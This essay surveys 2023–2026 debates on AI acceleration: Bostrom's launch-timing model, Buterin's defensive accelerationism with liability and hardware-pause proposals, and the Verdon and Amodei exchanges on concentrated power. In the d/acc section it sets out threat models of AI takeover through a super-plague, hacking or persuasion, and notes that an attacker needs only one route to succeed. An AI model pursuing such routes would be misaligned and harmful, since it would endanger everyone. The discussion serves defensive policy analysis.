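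In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, the average would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

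The 97% figure compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, an option few safety advocates support. Bostrom himself notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, which was also the most popular answer among the safety researchers in Field's survey.

The rest of the paper is therefore more useful, because it is about how long to wait. When the initial risk is low, the best policy is usually to launch at once. When it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years. The best delay is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. Very fast research soon removes most of the risk, and very slow research makes waiting almost pointless, so both favour an early launch.

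Bostrom's model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, which works out to 2.5% if people have an average of 40 years left. The real figure is about 0.75%, because much of the world's population is young. Correcting this should make the best delays longer, though perhaps not by much. When Bostrom assumed that deaths would drop almost to zero once AGI became available, the best pauses lengthened only moderately.

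He also considers when to pause, and in many of his scenarios the best plan is to move quickly towards AGI and then pause for months or a small number of years before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test their methods on it directly, so he expects rapid safety progress in the first months. Under this plan, safety advocates would have to accept speed now, and accelerationists would have to accept a pause when AGI's benefits were close.

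Clark (2026) summarised the paper in *Import AI 445*. Häggström attacked it in *Full speed ahead!*, objecting that it leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom had done more than almost anyone to defend. He suspects that Bostrom will disown the paper's reckless conclusions by saying that he only followed one viewpoint to see where it led. Bostrom says something close to that in a preface on LessWrong, where he warns that the paper omits important factors and that the analysis including future people "might never get done".

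The paper is less of a reversal than Häggström suggests. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that anyone who counts only existing people should put more weight on speed, and would have to balance deaths from old age against the risk of catastrophe. The paper differs from his earlier work in which viewpoint he chose to develop.

Häggström's objection about preferences is stronger. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of death in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd. Bostrom notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and he adjusts for this caution using a typical value from health economics. But the adjustment lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%, because it still treats 1,400 years as worth some 14 times as much as 40. Nobody has ever chosen between such lifespans,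 so it is doubtful that a number estimated from ordinary medical choices applies.

He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Consent matters because people's interests conflict. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. If so, the people who run the labs could sincerely want everyone to benefit from AI and still launch too early.

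Häggström also counts Amodei as an accelerationist, because Amodei insists in a 2026 essay on pushing ahead with AI. Sacks had accused Amodei's company of fearmongering months before. Neither label fits Amodei well, and later that year he called for a slower pace.

### Whether a pause would end

The calculations so far treat a delay as a fixed number of years, but some people fear that a pause would last much longer than intended. The LessWrong user wolajacy argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (November 30, 2026) that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, and that now may be the best chance to build it.

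According to wolajacy, only cheaper computing and rising investment drive AI. Computing gets cheaper slowly, and investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would frighten investors and probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. A 30-year stall would lead to the deaths of at least 1.8 billion people now alive, so if only people now alive are counted, it would be justified only if it reduced the risk by more than 22 percentage points.

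Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, had rejected this fear three weeks earlier. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that a halt would last extremely long, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

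Grace's argument is the stronger one, though it is brief. If computing keeps getting cheaper, as wolajacy expects, restarting also gets cheaper with every year of the pause, even if investors have become wary. That makes a permanent halt unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a damaging one of ten or twenty years, and Grace's analogy doesn't help us estimate how likely that is.

### Cures without general-purpose AI

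Guy Raveh, commenting on Barnett's essay, suggested that people could have the cures early and the dangerous systems late, which would make the trade-off less painful. He wrote that most of AI's scientific advances so far seem to have come from specialised biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while large language models have caused most of the problems. Developers could therefore speed up work on the tools and slow down work on the language models.

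Barnett replied that specialised tools would not be enough. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects cures for ageing and cancer to need the same broad economic progress, which only general-purpose AI workers could speed up. In his view, the abilities that make those workers useful also make them dangerous, so removing the danger would mean giving up much of the benefit.

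## Defensive accelerationism: Vitalik Buterin's position between the camps

Raveh's suggestion to speed up useful tools and hold back dangerous ones resembles an older idea that Vitalik Buterin has tried to turn into a programme for both camps. In November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin (2023) replied to it in the essay *My techno-optimism* and named his position d/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and this range of meanings later caused some trouble.

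Buterin openly sought support from both camps. He told supporters of e/acc that d/acc is a more selective subspecies of their own view, and told effective altruists that it is a rebranding of one of their ideas. The people he thanks for comments include Nate Soares and Jaan Tallinn, from the safety side, and Sriram Krishnan, who leaned toward accelerationism and two years later attacked the "AI safety industrial complex" while working at the White House. Their comments are weak evidence of agreement, since people often comment on drafts they disagree with.

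### Direction as well as speed

Buterin starts from a position close to Andreessen's. He points to a chart of life expectancy that shows both world wars as only dips in a century-long rise, and he calls the costs of even a decade's delay "incredibly high". He also thinks the FDA, the US drug regulator, is far too cautious.

Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about where technology's good results come from. When technology has done damage, later technology has often repaired it, but only because people chose to make that happen. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. Buterin doubts that the pursuit of profit alone would have produced these results, so he wants people to decide which technologies to speed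 up.

The general principle is called differential technological development. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) defines it as the idea that humanity should do less to develop dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that improve safety. Nielsen traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, and Buterin acknowledges drawing on the idea.

Buterin adds a concern about who ends up with the power. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) describes the result as two axes, one running from offence to defence and the other from technologies that only a big group can deploy to those that a small group can. Differential development, as Nielsen defines it, might well favour a government system that records every conversation and catches every terrorist, but Buterin would reject it.

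Buterin thinks the two axes are connected, because free societies do best where defence is easy. Switzerland could leave most decisions to its cantons and referendums partly because mountains protected it, while the Eurasian steppe, which is easy to invade, is not known for good government. If attack is easy, people need a strong protector, and the protector tends to stay in charge. The history is suggestive at best, since Afghanistan is also mountainous but has not had similarly free government.

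Buterin's other argument comes from his own experience. Gitcoin Grants, which funds public projects in the Ethereum community, had given a lot of money to some Twitter influencers whom many members disliked. He proposed letting people pay to *reduce* a project's funding, and "lots of people hated it". He concluded that decentralised communities reward good things fairly well but handle punishment badly, and usually leave it to a central board or a mob. Defensive technology reduces the need for punishment. If a vaccine arrives quickly, for instance, there is less reason to go after people who spread the virus.

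### Four fields, and two worked examples

Buterin judges technologies by whether they make it easier to act against other people's interests or easier for people to protect themselves, preferably without a large central authority. He applies this test to four fields. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), matches three of them to ways an AI might take over the world.

| Field | What an AI might do | Defences Buterin favours |
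|---|---|---|
| Physical | (no match given) | Infrastructure that survives broken supply chains; satellite internet |
| Biological | Release a super-plague | Air filters, cheap tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hack our computers | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, cryptography |
| Information | Persuade us to trust it, or to distrust each other | Prediction markets; Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X when users across the political spectrum approve them |

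Reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is more easily in cyber defence than in information defence. A thief who empties a digital wallet is clearly in the wrong, but it is harder to agree on who is in the wrong when a news story is disputed.

His biological example is a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, and scientists publish its genetic sequence. Pocket air testers download an update to detect it. Within weeks, any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open-source instructions. Meanwhile, air filters already installed in buildings slow the spread, and 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak disappears within two months.

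An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. For a rough calculation, suppose the 60% who cooperate pass the virus to nobody. Transmission falls to 40% of what it was, so the outbreak shrinks only if the filters have already brought the average below 2.5. If masks and staying at home are only half as effective, the filters must bring it below about 1.4. For a virus that would otherwise spread from each case to five people, the filters would have to cut transmission by half in the first scenario and by more than 70% in the second. Reductions that large would be hard to achieve with ventilation, though filters work without anyone obeying an order.

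For cybersecurity, Buterin's favourite tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a website wants to keep out spammers who open thousands of accounts. Today it might demand a phone number or block whole countries. Buterin would use the digital signature that a government puts on a passport:

1. The user's phone reads the signed passport data and keeps it private.
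2. It computes a proof that the data carries a valid signature from a particular country.
3. It adds a code calculated from the passport and the site's name, so that a second account from the same passport would produce the same code.
4. The website checks the proof and the code, and learns only that this is a citizen who hasn't signed up before.

In 2023, hundreds of people at Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro, used an application based on similar proofs to vote anonymously and show that they were residents. Thousands later used it for conference tickets. The passport version protects privacy well, but it still relies on a central authority. A government could refuse someone a passport or issue passports to people who don't exist.

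### Whether anyone can sort offence from defence

Two days after Buterin's first essay, Nielsen (2023) published *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, a sympathetic commentary that also contains some of the best objections. He doubts that people can classify technologies reliably. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. Defining a technology as offensive if the people who have it can use it to kill those who don't would wrongly include vaccines, since a group can kill by withholding one. Nielsen finds it more useful to ask whose interest a tool serves, though he admits that people who spread falsehoods often sincerely believe they are helping.

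Buterin anticipated some of this by comparing "defence" to "freedom", a word people find useful even though they argue about its edges. The comparison seems right for air filters, which are very hard to use as weapons, but it is less reassuring for research whose uses nobody knows yet. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes a 1954 American bomb test that produced an explosion of 15 megatons when its designers expected 6. They had misjudged a device they built themselves, and a committee trying to decide which future technologies are defensive would have even less information.

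### The gap where superintelligence should be

Buterin's four fields would be worth developing even if AI were harmless. In 2023 he admitted that they did little to answer the question of superintelligence, which he called the "big elephant in the room". He regards AI as a new kind of mind that could overtake ours, and thinks a hostile one might leave no survivors. He also fears what people could do with obedient AI. If OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, he writes, a political elite of 500 might use similar technology to control a whole country.

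Many people who worry about AI want one international body to develop it. Buterin objects that nobody trusts such a body. In nine small polls across three online platforms, he asked whether people would prefer a single organisation to monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead, or advanced AI to be delayed by ten years for everyone. The organisation was a company, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers are likely to dislike central control, since he founded a decentralised currency. The polls are therefore weak evidence about the public, but they suggest that a community of technology enthusiasts might accept a delay if the alternative were a monopoly.

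Opponents of a single body often prefer many competing AIs that keep one another in check. Buterin has tried to maintain a similar balance in Ethereum, where many people tried to keep any one program from running more than half the network. It took deliberate effort to cut the leading program's share from over 70% to under 45%. He expects such a balance to be much less stable among AIs that can improve themselves, because the strongest could pull ahead quickly and humans could not then restore the balance. Nielsen agrees, and notes that information markets often have one dominant winner.

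Buterin preferred a gradual merger of people and machines, beginning with AI tools that work alongside their users and moving on to brain-computer interfaces. He also asked whether a ban on the most advanced AI research might be more popular than licences if governments also required developers to open-source the models they were still allowed to build, though he did not quite endorse the idea. Nielsen was more pessimistic about the merger. He says that he can modify his open-source browser in principle but in practice takes what its makers give him, and he expects the same with technology inside our heads.

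All this could take decades, and safety advocates replied that we might have three years until AGI and another three until superintelligence. In that case, they argued, speeding up the good technologies isn't enough, and someone also has to slow down the bad ones. Buterin called this the most compelling objection to his position. In January 2025 he responded by proposing liability rules and, if those proved too weak, a pause built into the hardware.

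### Liability

Under liability rules, victims can sue whoever is responsible for the damage. Buterin likes this approach because it doesn't depend on details that go out of date. A law that covers models above a certain training cost, for example, looked fragile once the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He considers four groups that could pay.

- **Users** decide what the AI does, so he thinks the threat of a lawsuit works best on them. It would also encourage companies to build "mecha suits for the human mind", meaning tools that closely follow a person's intentions, in place of AIs that act on their own. Some users are too poor to pay for a catastrophe, or are anonymous. Buterin answers that a typical customer isn't, and would demand products that keep it out of court.
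- **Deployers** offer models to users as a service, and usually have more money. An open model may have no deployer to sue, but he expects the most powerful models to be closed.
- **Developers** build the models. Buterin compares their liability to a tax on control: if a company keeps control over what it has built, it must use some of that control, say 20%, for society's purposes.
- **Owners of hijacked equipment** would pay if an AI hacked their machines to cause a disaster. This would give everyone with a data centre or a biology laboratory a reason to secure it.

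Accelerationists could accept liability more easily than most regulation, because developers wouldn't need an official's permission to release a model. Buterin notes that libertarian-leaning economists often support liability.

Liability works worst in the cases that worry safety advocates most. A company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion whether its AI causes $10 billion or $10 trillion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Buterin also says that liability doesn't cover militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

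### A pause in the hardware

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one to two years. He refers to earlier proposals to register AI hardware and verify its location, and then suggests a more elaborate version:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Every week, the hardware needs new digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. Without all three, it stops running.
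3. The same signatures work for every device, so the three bodies can't keep one data centre running without keeping them all running.

The all-or-nothing rule is meant to prevent exemptions. When governments restrict a dangerous technology, they usually exempt their own armed forces, and a pause with that exemption would leave out the actors Buterin fears most. He contrasts his plan, which would limit everyone equally, with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win a decisive lead in AI and then force China to accept limits.

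Under Buterin's plan, the pause would begin if there were warning signs that a nearly superintelligent AI was starting to do things that risk catastrophic damage. He doesn't define these signs or say how the three bodies should judge them. Until then, the weekly signatures would arrive and developers would carry on as usual. The plan therefore resembles the late pause that Bostrom came to favour a year later. Buterin thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work, though he offers no evidence for that ratio.

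The design should concern a decentralist because the hardware needs all three signatures, so each body can shut down almost all of the world's AI by itself. It couldn't use this power to favour a friendly country, since everyone's machines would stop together, but it could threaten to withhold its signature to get something else it wanted. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that danger but also make a justified pause harder to trigger.

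Timing may be a bigger difficulty. Hardware sold before the rule takes effect wouldn't contain the chip. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and nobody retired old machines, hardware with the chip would take a little over three years to reach 90% of the total and nearly seven to reach 99%. Buterin was planning for superintelligence in as little as five years, so manufacturers would have had to start almost immediately, long before anyone had seen a warning sign.

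A critic quoted by Coinlive called the pause naive unless armies enforced it, which the critic was sure would never happen. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. That is a fair answer to someone with an easier plan, but many accelerationists would prefer no pause at all.

### Whether defence could hold

Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He expects laptops to be able to do what today's supercomputers can do in about five years, so a pause only provides time to build defences. Much then depends on whether those defences could ever be good enough.

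Nielsen doubts that d/acc is enough, for a reason that doesn't depend on AI. There may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that anyone could easily make and that could destroy civilisation, and we are safe from them only because we don't yet know how they work. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such technologies exist. If they do, he thinks it is a good start but leaves out the main problem, which is how to avoid discovering them. Even research into defence could make such a discovery more likely.

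An AI that wanted to take over would also have an advantage over defenders, because it would need only one of the routes in the table to work. Excellent cybersecurity, for example, is little help against a plague. An attack might also leave less time to respond than the problems in Buterin's success stories, such as damage to the ozone layer, which built up slowly enough for people to notice and act. His argument from past repairs, like the accelerationists' argument from evolution, holds only if we survive the first failure.

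Buterin hardly disputes that defences would be inadequate against a superintelligence in the long run. In 2023 he wrote that people working with ordinary tools could not compete with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster, which is why he wants people to merge with it. The defences are meant only to make an early, imperfect AI less likely to succeed and to protect people from one another in the meantime. People who expect the first superintelligence to be overwhelming will find that inadequate, but those who expect a series of weaker and clumsier systems have good reason to want filters and secure computers now.

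### Money, companies and conferences

The first money for defensive accelerationism came from a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, that Buterin received in 2021. Some of the proceeds went to Balvi, which funds only open-source projects to defend against COVID and other airborne diseases. In late 2023, Buterin listed work on germ-killing ultraviolet light, air filters in India and Sri Lanka, the vaccine projects RaDVaC and PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which looks for early signs of epidemics in public data. A year later he reported progress on the vaccines and wider recognition that indoor air matters. He did not give the total value of the grants or estimate how much illness they had prevented.

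In *Introducing def/acc at EF* (May 2024), the investor Matt Clifford announced a programme for founders of companies building defensive technology at Entrepreneurs First, a London firm that helps people start businesses. Clifford had recently advised the British government on setting up its AI Safety Institute. He writes that we can deal with a dangerous technology by banning or regulating it, which he calls blunting the spear, or by building better defences, which he calls strengthening the shield. He considers better defences "close to a free lunch".

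Founders received living expenses for 12 weeks. If Clifford's firm then chose to invest, it paid $125,000 for 8% of the company and another $125,000 for shares to be priced later. Microsoft added up to $350,000 in cloud credits. Clifford confirms that the programme ran in 2024, but the successes on his website, such as PolyAI and Tractable, are drawn from all of his firm's investments. Microsoft's announcement doesn't name any of the startups. The programme shows that founders could raise money for defence, but not whether they built anything that protects people.

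Larger sums came in 2025, when Valthos, which makes biodefence software, raised $30 million from OpenAI and the venture firms Founders Fund and Lux Capital, according to TBPN Digest's *Valthos raises 30M from Founders Fund, Lux Capital and OpenAI* (2025). One of its aims is to predict more reliably, before expensive tests, whether a drug designed on a computer will work. Valthos has left manufacturing and supply chains for later, although Buterin's 2042 story depends on local facilities that can make the vaccine.

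OpenAI then led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI leads 15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity*. The company plans to map the biological threats that AI makes possible and prepare treatments before they appear. Its work illustrates Nielsen's problem with classification better than nuclear weapons do, because the treatments are plainly defensive but the map would also be useful to a terrorist.

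Together the two companies raised $45 million, compared with the $250,000 that Clifford's firm offered each startup. Both fit Buterin's description of defensive technology, though it isn't clear that his essays influenced either one. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to fund biological defences, since better ones make it easier to justify selling more capable models.

Buterin's government examples are less detailed. He mentions zero-knowledge proofs in government identity documents and Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising, which he sees as a way to encourage information defence, but he reports no results from either.

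In 2023, Nielsen asked how markets would have to change for anyone to pay for enough of this work. Safety is often a public good. For example, preventing a pandemic benefits everyone, including people who paid nothing toward prevention. He estimates that the makers of the COVID vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) returned to the question of how to supply enough safety while still enjoying the benefits of technology.

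Buterin's partial answer is "deep funding", a way to divide money among open-source projects. Human jurors make small comparisons, such as which of two pieces of software contributed more to a third. Competing AI models then estimate the comparisons the jurors didn't make, and the method combines the models whose estimates best match the jurors' answers. This might help donors spend their money more wisely, particularly on obscure software that popularity contests overlook. It doesn't solve the harder part of Nielsen's question, which was where the money will come from.

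### Who joined

In November 2024 Buterin and three others organised a day of d/acc talks at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* lists speakers from the prediction market Polymarket, the software company Protocol Labs and the Community Notes team at X, as well as Emad Mostaque of Schelling AI. Two economists joined Buterin on the final panel (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024, *d/acc closing panel*). One of them, Robin Hanson, had written a fairly positive response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin was delighted that specialists in such different fields took an interest in one another's work, but most of the listed speakers were already close to his circle.

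Clifford's programme drew more people from the safety side. Jack Clark of Anthropic agreed to take part, alongside Reid Hoffman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, interviewed Buterin and advertised the programme to its listeners. Clifford belongs somewhere between the two camps. He has spent his career trying to speed up technology, but he also spent a year working on AI safety for a government.

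No leader of e/acc appears among these organisers, speakers and advisers. Verdon debated Buterin in 2026 but did not join him. Late that year, Buterin was still arguing for distributed defences in an essay reported by EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*. The investments come closest to joint action. Founders Fund, technology investor Peter Thiel's venture firm, invested in one biodefence company, and Halcyon Futures, which funds AI safety projects, invested in another. But investors who expect a profit haven't given anything up, and neither firm had to endorse liability or a pause. On d/acc, the camps so far share only the premise that better defences are worth having.

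Supporters are hard to count because people can use the label for very different things. Buterin warns against caring about defence but not decentralisation, and Clifford's version moves somewhat towards that position. It includes missile defence and tools for governments, and Microsoft became the exclusive cloud supplier to a group of startups inspired by a philosophy of avoiding central choke points. Other people have kept decentralisation but dropped defence, and Buterin reports that some who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE".

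## Fear of concentrated power: two exchanges in 2026

Verdon never joined Buterin's programme, but he agreed to argue with him about it. They did so on March 25, 2026, in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a 98-minute podcast episode from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. In August, Dario Amodei and the investor Gavin Baker had a similar public argument about Anthropic. All four men worry that AI could give too much power to too few people. They disagree about how that would happen, and therefore about whether rules for AI would prevent it or cause it.

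### Buterin's fear of a permanent dictatorship

One of the hosts, a16z crypto's chief technology officer Eddy Lazzarin, was not neutral about slowing AI down. When Andreessen's firm, a16z, rebroadcast the episode in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), its catalogue also included an episode with Lazzarin called *The Case Against an AI Pause*.

According to Coinlive, Buterin told Verdon that AI carries two main risks. One is that the wrong people might get hold of it and cause a catastrophe. The other, which worries him more, is that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Earlier dictatorships, however strong, had weaknesses and escape routes, but with AI, a regime could watch everyone, predict what they will do and stop dissent before it forms. He said even a four-year slowdown would be worthwhile to reduce these risks.

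If we count only deaths among people now alive, a four-year delay would have to cut the risk that AI kills everyone by up to about 3 percentage points to be worthwhile. But Buterin fears a permanent dictatorship, which could ruin the lives of everyone born under it without killing anybody. A delay that made one less likely might be worthwhile even if it saved no lives.

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he had explained how one group might get far enough ahead to take control. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, an AI that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, its percentage lead increases.

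To see how quickly, suppose that each AI's growth rate is proportional to its current capability. An AI at level 1 improves at a rate of 10% a year, and one at level 2 improves at 20%. An AI that starts at level x then reaches x / (1 − 0.1xt) after t years. Here are two that start at 1 and 1.1:

| Year | Follower | Leader | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
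| 8 | 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

The gap hardly changes for five years but is overwhelming by the ninth. No real system could follow this curve to the end, because the formula makes the leader infinitely capable soon after year nine. But if growth roughly follows the curve for a while, a rival that seems close behind can be too far back to catch up a year or two later. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100. Whoever made the discovery could use that power to find the next improvements before anyone else.

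### Verdon's fear of a single AI

Verdon gave his own account in detail in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview published on July 2. He recorded it at Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference venue central to the rationalist and AI safety communities. The interviewer, physicist Steve Hsu, largely agreed with him. John Greer, who was filming the conversation for a documentary, told Verdon that someone there had objected to giving him a platform. Verdon said he had come to argue with safety advocates and hoped for a synthesis of the two views.

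He and Buterin start in the same place. Verdon told Manifold that the greatest danger is "a huge gap in capabilities", because a company or country far ahead of the others could predict what they will do and dominate them. Asked for his nightmare, he described roughly the following sequence:

1. Safety advocates convince the public that ordinary people can't be trusted with AI.
2. A ban works only if nobody can break it, so a world government takes control of computing power everywhere, down to the person building a machine in a basement.
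3. The leading labs merge with this government and run one dominant AI.
4. So much power in one place attracts self-interested people, whom Verdon calls "parasites", and they take over from the well-meaning founders.
5. The AI understands the population well enough to manufacture consent for anything, so democracy becomes an illusion.

The result is very nearly the dictatorship Buterin described, and Verdon says he would rather die than let it happen. Buterin wants to slow AI down partly to prevent such a dictatorship, but Verdon thinks the attempt would bring one about.

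The fourth step is the strongest part of the argument because it doesn't require anyone in the safety camp to have bad motives. Verdon thinks Amodei is a good person, but objects that someone less honest could take over Amodei's company and would then control the most powerful AI in the world. Whoever takes over the centre of a centralised organisation controls all of it, while a system with many independent parts can keep working if it loses one. Verdon applies this reasoning to his allies too. He admires Elon Musk's plans for AI but wants Musk to have competitors.

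The second step is weaker. Most proposals to limit AI target large data centres, and the pause that Buterin has suggested would leave consumer devices alone. If only a data centre can train a dangerous model, nobody needs to search basements. Verdon could answer that training methods keep getting more efficient, so the authorities would have to control smaller and smaller machines. That is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but much less so to a pause of a year or two.

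Verdon also seems to expect a different growth curve from Buterin. He predicts that a shortage of power for today's chips will hold AI back for a while, and says that people who expected it to improve itself overnight overlooked the physical limits of computation. If he is right, the leader's competitors have time to catch up, and spreading AI widely could keep the leader in check. This forecast also suits his business, since his company is developing more energy-efficient chips.

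### Whether competition spreads power

Verdon's remedy for concentrated power is the variety that he and bayeslord praised in 2022. He says that large companies that stop exploring decline and give way to new ones, and that safety advocates want to "kill variance" so they can feel in control. Hsu suggested that safety advocates would happily accept variety if it carried little risk of disaster for humans. Verdon replied that this isn't possible, because the best innovations also come from rare events that nobody could predict.

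Variety doesn't necessarily keep power spread out, though. Imagine 1,024 equally good companies of the same size. Each year, a random half of them double in size and the rest shrink by half. After ten years, one company has doubled every time, and its share of the industry has grown from 0.1% to about 11% without any help from a regulator. Compounding gains concentrate power unless something breaks up the winners.

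In ordinary markets, big companies often become slow, their best people leave, and a startup finds something they missed. This may not happen in AI if the leading company can run millions of tireless AI researchers, who could explore more ideas than all of its rivals together. Verdon is right that any central body has limited throughput, however clever it is, but a leader only needs more throughput than everyone else to win.

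### Whether anyone can slow AI down

Both men favour open source and decentralisation. In the March debate, a16z crypto gave about 18 minutes to open software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, and about eight to whether AI should slow down.

Verdon told Manifold that the United States should extend free speech to what AI systems write and adopt a "Second Amendment" for computing power, modelled on the right to bear arms. He said that not everyone needs a supercomputer in the basement, but that the gap between citizens and the state should be smaller and everyone should own a personal AI. He called open source an imperfect but effective way to spread capability, and urged people who want a good future to contribute to it or to join labs other than the leading ones.

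Buterin could accept much of this, but his two fears conflict here. Open models make it harder for one group to control everyone, but they also give powerful AI to people who want to cause a catastrophe. Verdon answers that better AI can protect the systems that other AI attacks, but that again depends on how well defence works. The debate produced no joint proposal, so the two men agree only on a premise.

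They disagree more clearly about time. According to Coinlive, Buterin said he isn't opposed to AGI but thinks it would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He said a delay of 400 years would be unacceptable. He added that computing power alone can't speed up the kinds of progress that take account of people's lives, and pointed to American cities where some people build advanced technology while others sleep on the streets. But he doubted that humanity can choose the eight-year path.

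Verdon goes further and says that nobody has the power to stop progress. If the United States and China agreed to pause, he expects both would cheat because the gains would be too large. That is a good reason to distrust a pause based on promises, but a weaker reason to distrust one based on inspections or on hardware that stops working without permission, because large data centres are hard to hide.

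Verdon's own career also suggests that policy matters more than he admits. He told Manifold that he used Beff Jezos's provocative style to turn public opinion against over-regulating AI, and said of that fight, "we won, right? At least for now." If progress were unstoppable, he would have had nothing to win. He also believes in "hyperstition", the idea that people help bring about the futures they keep imagining. A more consistent version of his view is that nobody can stop AI everywhere, but people can affect who builds it and how soon.

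Verdon says in the interview that he once wanted pure decentralisation but now thinks a balance is better. He argues that because little information can reach the top of a large system, the top should send few instructions down. His model is the US central bank, which makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies. He therefore thinks some AI regulation might be acceptable. But he thinks no current proposal has the right scope, and he prefers no rules until people understand the technology.

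Buterin's hardware pause meets this test better than most AI laws do, because its only instruction is to run or stop. Verdon would presumably still reject it as central control.

Verdon had less in common with Connor Leahy, whom he debated in February 2024 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Leahy ran the AI safety company Conjecture and wanted governments to cap the computing power used for training. He challenged Verdon's faith in markets and argued that fast-moving technology needs regulation, while Verdon warned against heavy legislation and central control. Buterin also fears central authority, so he and Verdon could take that fear for granted. Their agreement in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of common ground with the safety camp than it might seem, because Buterin already stood between the two camps.

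### Gavin Baker and Dario Amodei

The August exchange began when Baker repeated a rumour on All-In, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". He took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to decide, together with the US government, who could use the most powerful AI. Sacks called the supposed remark "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

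Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called Baker's account "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. In the post that Amodei answered, Baker thanked another user for "setting the record straight" and said the larger issue was that serious people believed the story, because it fitted Amodei's public messages. That is a much weaker claim, since a rumour can fit someone's public messages and still be false. Baker's evidence was also second-hand. Even if Amodei had said it, he could have been predicting that one company would dominate without wanting it to.

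Amodei mostly replied to the broader charge. He called it a "false choice" that society must either concentrate AI in a few companies through regulation or distribute it widely. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley equate regulation with regulatory capture, while many people elsewhere see it as a way to restrain companies. He thinks both views are too simple and that the effect depends on the rule. He compared good institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than a mob does.

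He then defended Anthropic by saying that it tries to propose rules that slow down frontier labs and give smaller competitors an advantage. His examples included the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53 and federal testing that is stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. His description of SB 53 is slightly too generous, since a smaller company that trains a very large model still has some lighter duties under the law.

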